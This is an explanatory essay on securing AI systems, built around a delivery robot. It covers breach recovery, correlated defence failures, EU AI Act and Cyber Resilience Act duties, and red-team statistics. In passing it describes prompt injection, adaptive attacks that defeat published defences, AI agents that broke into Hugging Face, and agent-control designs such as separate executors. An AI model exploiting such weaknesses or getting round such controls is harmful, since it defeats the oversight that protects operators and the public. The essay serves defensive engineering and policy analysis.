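Once the attack is over, the company has to remove whatever the intruder left behind. Under the UK government's code, operators should write and test recovery plans for attacks aimed at AI systems, and make sure they can restore a known good state. Each robot could keep a read-only copy of its software and return to it on command. Restoring that copy would remove altered weights and malicious programs that reload at every start.

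The restored copy usually has the same flaw that let the intruder in, so the company has to fix the flaw before reconnecting the robot. The copy may also contain the intruder's changes. If the company keeps 30 daily backups of its server and the intruder arrived 40 days before anyone noticed, every backup contains them. Similarly, if a model learns every night from new street pictures, the company has to know when the bad pictures began. Stolen passwords still work after a restoration, so the company must replace them too.

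### When two layers fail together

Each of these measures leaves gaps, and designers hope that another measure covers them. If an attack gets past each of two measures one time in ten, and the failures are independent, it gets past both one time in a hundred.

Now suppose half of each layer's failures have a shared cause, such as a flaw in a chip that both rely on. The shared cause then occurs in 5% of attacks and defeats both layers. In the other 95%, each layer fails for its own reasons with probability q, where

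0.05 + 0.95q = 0.1,

so q is about 0.053. The chance that both fail is

0.05 + 0.95q² ≈ 0.053.

That is more than five times the figure for independent layers. Adding a third layer with the same weakness lowers it only to 5.0%, whereas removing nine-tenths of the shared cause lowers it to about 0.8%. The company should therefore check which weaknesses its layers share before it buys another.

Redundant components often have more in common than the design suggests. Keeping SGLang as a backup for vLLM, for example, gave no protection against the ShadowMQ flaw, because both contained it. Two language models that check each other's answers are both vulnerable to Rowhammer if they run on the same card. A spare robot can replace a broken one, but not if an attack disables every robot of that type. A company can't count on outside help either, because other users of the same inference engine or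 chip will need their supplier's engineers on the same day.

Writing the software twice helps less than one might expect. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program that students had written separately from the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because different people found the same parts of the problem difficult. Foerster and colleagues tried to protect their screen-reading agent by having a second, different model confirm the first model's reading of the screen, but they also designed changes to the picture that could mislead both.

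The robot would probably benefit most from differences between its main computer and its stop controller. They can use different processors, code and sensors at little cost, because the controller has so few functions. Running two unrelated inference engines in the cloud is harder to justify, because the company would have to keep both up to date and an intruder could attack the weaker one.

(The one-in-ten figures are guesses about attackers, and they can become one in one overnight when somebody publishes an exploit.)

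### Does tolerance excuse poor engineering?

Defenders of the strict reading can object that this gives companies an excuse, since a company that expects breaches may stop trying to prevent them. Finding and fixing flaws is expensive, they can argue, while a recovery plan is a document that nobody tests until something goes wrong. The UK government's code illustrates the worry. It lets operators choose controls according to cost and their "corporate risk tolerance", although a pedestrian whom a company's robot might hit has no say in that tolerance.

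The usual reply to the strict reading is that a company relying on having no exploitable flaw has no further barrier against an intruder if it is wrong about one. This is a little unfair, because the strict reading allows further barriers, though it gives no credit for them. A robot with one exploitable flaw fails the requirement whether or not it has a separate stop controller, even though the controller makes it safer for pedestrians. Nearly every real choice is between imperfect systems, and the strict reading offers no guidance for those choices.

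The objection still applies to a company that merely claims to be resilient. A good answer is to test the claim by assuming that a break-in has already succeeded. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test of this kind for AI agents. The researchers inserted the malicious action themselves instead of trying to deceive the model, and checked whether the controls outside the model would block it in 609 combinations of task and attack. The robot company could likewise give its testers full control of the route planner and see whether they can make the robot hurt a dummy.

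Tolerance doesn't lower the standard for the barriers. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a design in which an agent can propose an action but only a separate executor can carry it out, after checking that it matches the exact request a policy approved. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the executor refuses. Ma and Schmid concede that their guarantees fail if an attacker controls the executor. The executor, like the robot's stop controller, therefore has to be about as free of flaws as the strict side wants the whole system to be. It is also far smaller than the whole system, so proof and exhaustive testing are realistic.

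### Losses that recovery cannot undo

Restoring a server doesn't undo the theft of the network's weights. The thief can sell them and can use them in private to find pictures that mislead the network, which makes later attacks on the robots easier. The company could train a new model, but the same pictures often mislead similar models too.

The company can slow down the copying of a model by limiting the server's outgoing traffic. At one megabit per second, which is plenty for text messages about parcels, copying a 14-gigabyte model takes 31 hours instead of two minutes, and somebody may notice. The limit has to be set in separate equipment, because an intruder could remove it from the server. It doesn't protect the copy of the pedestrian model in each robot, because a thief can carry the robot away, and physical attacks have defeated the trusted execution environments meant to protect such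 copies.

Leaked personal data is worse than a leaked password in one respect, because a customer can change her password in a minute but can't easily change her home address. The only sure protection is not to have the data. If a delivery company deletes its robots' footage after a day, an intruder who copies everything at once gets one day of street scenes instead of a year's.

Restoring a robot's software from a backup doesn't undo an injury to a pedestrian, so the limits on harm have to work the first time. Some of these limits don't need software. A 40-kilogram robot has 80 joules of kinetic energy at two metres per second and 720 at six. If its motors and gears can't drive it faster than two metres per second on level ground, an attacker who controls all its software still can't get it to 720 joules there.

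## What the law requires and what counts as evidence

The voluntary 2019 guidelines can plausibly be read in either the strict or the graded sense. Two EU laws have since made resistance to attack a legal duty. The AI Act covers AI systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that can connect to another device or a network. Both laws adopt the graded reading, although each has a sentence that comes close to the strict one.

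### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act's main duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. If the delivery robot counts as high-risk, it must meet the requirements of the official text in the European Commission's *Article 15*. Such systems "shall be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

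A defender of the strict reading can make a good case from this sentence because it has no qualification, whereas the paragraph before it only requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The lawmakers clearly knew how to write a softer duty but didn't write one for attacks.

The rest of the article weakens that case. It requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and technical solutions that are appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as data poisoning and altered inputs. An attack only has to be resolved if it has at least partly succeeded, so the lawmakers must have expected some attacks to succeed. Nolte and colleagues also concluded that the remaining risk only has to be acceptable.

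Recital 76 supports them. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they impose no duties. This one calls for a level of cybersecurity "appropriate to the risks" and mentions attacks through the underlying infrastructure as well as through training data and models. It also includes attempts to compromise a system's "security properties". This fills a small gap, because the binding sentence concerns attempts to alter a system, and a thief who copies the robot's weights alters nothing. Article 15 lists confidentiality attacks further down, so the lawmakers probably meant to cover theft too.

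According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave providers more time to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

### Vulnerable, exploitable, exploited

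The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of flaw and attaches a different duty to each.

| Term | Definition | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit | Document it, and fix it without delay "in relation to the risks" |
| Exploitable vulnerability | One that an adversary could use effectively under practical operating conditions | If it is known, remove it before selling the product |
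| Actively exploited vulnerability | One that a malicious actor has reliably been shown to have used without the system owner's permission | Report it, starting with a warning within 24 hours |

The second duty is the closest that either law comes to the strict reading, but the European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* states that makers don't have to ensure that a product is free from all vulnerabilities. They have to judge case by case whether a flaw is exploitable, considering whether the product ever runs the faulty code, what access an attacker needs, and whether other controls already block the attack. In the Commission's example, an attacker could skip a smartphone's password check by opening the phone and disturbing its chip with a laser, but the maker may conclude that nobody could reasonably do this in practice.

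The same flaw might count as exploitable in the delivery robot, because it drives around unattended and a thief could take it to a garage and work on it for a week. Exploitability in this sense depends on how people use the product, unlike the base severity score of a CVE entry. The European Commission also expects the threat model to fit the use. Makers of products for critical infrastructure may have to consider attacks by foreign states, while makers of household products can usually assume weaker attackers.

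A product without known exploitable flaws can still break the law. The European Parliament and Council also require secure default settings, a limited attack surface, protection of essential functions even after an incident, and techniques that reduce an incident's impact. The default-settings requirement largely settles the earlier dispute about tools without a login. If a maker sells a server program that by default accepts connections from anyone on the internet, a warning in the manual probably won't be enough. The lawmakers said they wanted products to reach the market with "fewer vulnerabilities", which is a matter of degree.

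### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers, and when

The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products that reach the market before then are exempt unless the maker substantially modifies them later. The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026 and covers older products. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the deadlines: a warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an actively exploited flaw, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available.

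A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger this reporting deadline, because a researcher isn't a malicious actor. It is less clear whether an AI agent like those that broke into Hugging Face counts as one. This may not matter much, since makers must also report severe incidents affecting a product's security, whether or not anyone meant harm.

The Act excludes medical devices, cars and other type-approved motor vehicles, certified aviation products and marine equipment, which have their own rules. It therefore doesn't cover some of the AI systems that could do the most harm, such as diagnostic software and driver assistance. The European Commission notes that drones in the low-risk "open" category may be covered, because they need no certificate. A pavement robot is probably covered too.

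But the robot company could avoid the Act by building robots only for its own use, because on the Commission's interpretation that doesn't count as placing them on the market. Pedestrians would face the same danger from these robots as from robots the company had bought. The AI Act doesn't have this gap, because it also applies when a provider puts a system into service for its own use.

If the company sells its robots, the Act also covers the cloud service that sends them orders, provided the company developed or commissioned the service and the robots need it to perform one of their functions. Open-source packages are mostly exempt if their developers don't earn money from them. A company that builds such a package into a product has to exercise due diligence, report any flaw it finds to the package's maintainers, and share any fix it writes with them.

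Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity duty if the product and the maker's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and the maker's declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires. Article 15 covers poisoned training data and altered inputs, which the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements don't mention. A robot maker that had secured only its ordinary software therefore couldn't truthfully make the declaration.

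### Does "known" reward not looking?

Suppose two companies develop similar robots. One spends €5,000 looking for security flaws before launch, finds 30 exploitable ones and takes two months to fix them. The other doesn't look, knows of no flaws and launches on time. Taken by itself, the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities favours the second company, although its robots are less secure.

Other duties reduce this advantage. Makers must assess the risks of their product, identify its vulnerabilities and apply "effective and regular tests". The second company therefore breaks the law too, but an authority may find this hard to prove, because the Act doesn't specify how much testing is effective. If the first company launched without fixing its product's flaws, its report would be the evidence against it.

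The Act doesn't define "known", but manufacturers must exercise due diligence over third-party components and keep a list of them. The second company can therefore hardly claim that it didn't know about a CVE entry for a library in its robot, though it can still say so of any flaw that only its own search would have revealed.

Product liability law does more to remove the incentive to avoid looking for flaws. The European Commission explains that under the new Product Liability Directive a maker is liable for damage from a defective product even if it was not at fault, and that cybersecurity requirements help determine whether the product was defective. A maker can usually defend itself by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. This test is objective, so a company gains nothing by not looking. The directive compensates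 only individuals, though, for losses such as injury and damaged property, so a business whose secrets an attacker stole through the same flaw would have to rely on other law.

AI tools that find flaws cheaply should make it harder for a company to excuse not knowing about them. A company could once argue that a thorough search would take skilled people months. If a model can do much of that work for a few thousand euros, a company that skips it will struggle to call its tests effective. The law can therefore come to require more thorough testing without any change to its wording. This seems the most natural interpretation of the clause, but no court can have applied it yet because it takes effect only in December 2027.

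The same tools make it harder to sell a product with no known flaws. Mythos Preview found hundreds of flaws in a browser that an earlier model had already searched. A company that runs each new model on its code might learn of more exploitable flaws before every planned launch. It could be tempted to run the search just after the launch instead, because the ban applies only when a product is placed on the market. In the Commission's example, new flaws are discovered while a laptop is still on a shop's shelf. The maker doesn't have to fix the laptop before somebody buys it, but it may have to offer an update as soon as the buyer switches it on. A company that delayed its search would still have to fix the flaws, but its customers would be exposed in the meantime.

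Some flaws are also known to others but not to the company that uses the software. Most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source maintainers still have no fix, and many companies that use the affected packages can't know about them. If a flaw counted as known as soon as anyone knew about it, these companies would break the law without any way of finding out. The clause makes more sense if it covers what a company knew or should have known.

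The Act is harder to apply to trained models because its definition of a vulnerability includes a "susceptibility", which seems to describe a language model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's text. Specialists have known for years about prompt injection, which exploits this tendency, and attackers can use it in practice. Taken literally, the Act would prohibit selling almost any product in which a language model reads other people's messages.

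The lawmakers surely didn't intend that. The most likely solution is to rely on the Commission's point about existing controls. If the model can't send data or unlock a parcel compartment without a separate check, an attacker who deceives it gains little, and the maker can argue that the flaw isn't exploitable in that product. Compliance with the Act's most demanding clause would then depend on how well the rest of the product limits the damage.

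### Criticism from industry and the Commission's answer

DIGITALEUROPE's *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) asked the Commission to soften the rule on known flaws. The trade association wanted makers to issue patches only for flaws that affect security in the product's intended use. It also wanted good procedures for handling flaws to be enough when a maker can't update a product remotely before selling it. The second request has a practical basis, since boxed products may already be in a warehouse when someone finds a flaw. But it would let the robot company knowingly sell a robot that a stranger could hijack, as long as it had a plan to fix the flaw.

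The Commission published its final guidance on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, but cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) predicts that the authorities enforcing the Act will treat it as their reference point. The law firm Freshfields reports that makers may weigh a flaw's severity, the ease of exploiting it and the possible harm against a genuine reason for briefly delaying an update. For example, a slightly later update might fix several flaws at once, or an immediate one might take a critical system offline unnecessarily. Cost, commercial strategy and the maker's appetite for risk are not sufficient reasons by themselves. This is stricter than the UK government's code, which lets operators choose controls according to their "corporate risk tolerance".

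Another complaint was that the law might discourage repairs. Makers have to reassess a product after a "substantial modification", so a broad definition of that term could make every security fix expensive. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* says the final text reduces this risk for routine fixes. The coalition represents companies that have to comply, so its approval suggests that the guidance is workable for them but doesn't show that it protects users.

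### Standards and certificates

Companies often show that they comply with an EU product law by following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. For the cybersecurity duty in the AI Act, the planned standard is *prEN 18282*, which a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing. The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date, and the committee plans to publish the final version on 12 January 2027. Following the standard creates no legal presumption until the Commission cites it.

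The draft covers only AI-specific attacks and leaves ordinary software and infrastructure to other standards. It divides the measures against each type of attack into the same five tasks as Article 15: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. It also sets requirements for testing, including what testers should assume the attacker knows. CEN-CENELEC treats the requirement as graded rather than strict: "It is not possible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks." Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another if it can justify the choice. This flexibility is sensible because no known technique fully stops prompt injection, but a provider could also use it to excuse a weak defence.

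ETSI, a third European standards body, turned the UK government's voluntary code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard sets baseline security requirements for an AI system from design to retirement. Following it can help a company organise its work but gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the European Commission had not cited any of the Cyber Resilience Act's own standards by 27 July 2026. Most makers may assess their own products. The Commission's *CRA draft guidance* explains that stricter procedures apply to products whose core function matters for security, such as operating systems and routers. A smartphone doesn't fall into that category just because it contains an operating system, and the same reasoning applies to a delivery robot. If the robot is a high-risk AI system,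 its maker generally follows the AI Act's assessment procedure instead.

A certificate adds an outsider's judgment. Certificates under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 have three levels: basic, substantial and high. For a basic certificate, evaluators have to do little more than review the technical documents. For a high one, they must use penetration tests to check whether the product resists skilled attackers. A customer who asks only whether the robot is "certified", which is how the 2020 assessment list words the question, won't learn which level the certificate has.

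Even a rigorous security certificate covers only a particular version, configuration and list of threats. In 2017, researchers found that a code library in Infineon's security chips generated encryption keys that an attacker could work out. The library had passed evaluation under Common Criteria, the international scheme on which the EU has since based its own. The evaluators hadn't checked for this weakness, though they weren't obviously careless. Estonia had to replace the digital certificates on some 750,000 national identity cards.

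### Penetration tests and 300 failed attacks

A penetration test can prove that a product has a serious flaw, but a test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The product may be very secure, or the testers may have been inexperienced, short of time or barred from the weakest part of the system.

If two teams search for flaws independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws in the robot's software and the second finds 15, with ten on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 15 are probably about half of all the flaws, which makes the total about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. This estimate is probably too low, because some flaws are easier to find and both teams will tend to find those.

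For attacks that succeed only some of the time, such as prompt injection, testers can estimate a success rate. Suppose they make 300 independent attempts to get the robot company's language model to reveal an address, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail would be

(1 − p)^300.

If each attack attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300, which equals 5% when p is about 0.00994. If the true success rate were higher than about 1%, 300 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. More generally, if n attempts all fail, the limit is about 3/n. If one of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the limit would be about 1.6%.

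An attack success rate of 1% offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the rate is at most one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts, all of them failures. A program could make that many attempts, but a human team couldn't.

The attempts must also be independent. Suppose the testers used 30 methods and tried ten wordings of each, and the method almost entirely determines whether an attack works. They then have only about 30 independent results, and the limit rises to almost 10%. Reports of such tests should therefore give the number of distinct methods as well as the number of attempts.

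The most important limitation is that the calculation applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. The 300 attempts are a sample of the testers' own methods, and a real attacker may use others. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on published defences showed how large the difference in results can be. More attempts of the same kind would have made the 1% figure more precise but no more relevant to an adaptive attacker.

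The result also becomes outdated when the company changes the model, its instructions or its tools. A company can even get a perfect score by accident if it blocks every attack that succeeded and reruns the same list, and that score won't show whether the model resists new attacks. In the fairest test, the testers have full knowledge of the defences, a fixed budget and a new set of attacks, and the company publishes the failures as well as the final score.

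### Records of fixes

A company's repair record shows how it responds when someone finds a flaw, which no test before launch can show. The European Parliament and Council require makers to keep an inventory of software components, covering at least the packages a product uses directly, and to handle flaws throughout a support period that must normally last at least five years. Buyers must be able to see the month and year it ends. Once an update is available, the maker must publish information about the flaws fixed, but may wait until users have had a chance to install the update if publishing sooner would be too risky.

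That last duty addresses the problem with Ollama's memory error, where the fix was available long before the flaw had a catalogue entry. An operator who read the maker's notices would have known why the update was urgent. (Whether the duty would apply to Ollama itself depends on whether its developers make money from it.)

Buyers should look at how quickly a maker fixes flaws and how many known flaws remain open. The number of flaws it has fixed is a poor measure of security. Mozilla's monthly total of fixes rose sharply in 2026 because it searched harder, and a maker that fixed none may not have looked for any. If customers preferred products with few published flaws, makers would have a reason not to disclose them.

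The record still depends partly on the maker's honesty. The 24-hour deadline for reporting an exploited flaw starts when the maker becomes aware of it, which the Commission takes to mean once an initial assessment gives reasonable certainty. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU's reporting platform did not record when makers became aware of actively exploited flaws when it opened in September 2026. An authority that suspects a late report would have to work out the date from the maker's own files.

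### Secure against whom?

This evidence is meaningful only relative to a threat model, and most companies describe theirs vaguely, if at all. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), proposed five security levels that make security claims more specific. Each level is defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a system can probably stop from stealing a model's weights.

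| Level | Attacker | Rough limit on the attacker's resources | Example for the robot company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 | A curious student |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | A criminal who scans the internet for unpatched servers |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million | A gang that bribes an engineer |
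| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | A foreign agency with many targets |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | The same agency, if it wanted this model above all |

The levels give customers a specific claim to question. If the robot company claims level 3, a customer can ask what would happen if an engineer accepted a bribe, and the company can't answer by pointing to its firewall. The levels also make it easier to spot security claims that are too broad. Nevo and colleagues thought in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5, so by their assessment any company that claimed its weights were safe from everyone was wrong.

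The scale fits theft better than other attacks. Someone who wants the robot to misread a pedestrian may need only a sticker, and how hard that attack is depends more on the neural network than on how well the company guards its servers. A robot maker could reasonably claim level 3 for its weights, level 2 for its radio link and no level for its cameras, and it would need separate evidence for each. Evidence for the highest levels is especially hard to get, because two consultants testing for a fortnight can learn little about what 100 people could do in a year.

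A security level also needs a date, because attackers can do more with the same money as tools improve. In Epoch AI's experiment, an open-weight model carried out the Firefox attacks with roughly the time and money that Nevo and colleagues assumed an amateur would have, although an amateur might not be able to repeat them. A company that earned level 2 in 2024 may now meet only level 1, even if its defences haven't changed.
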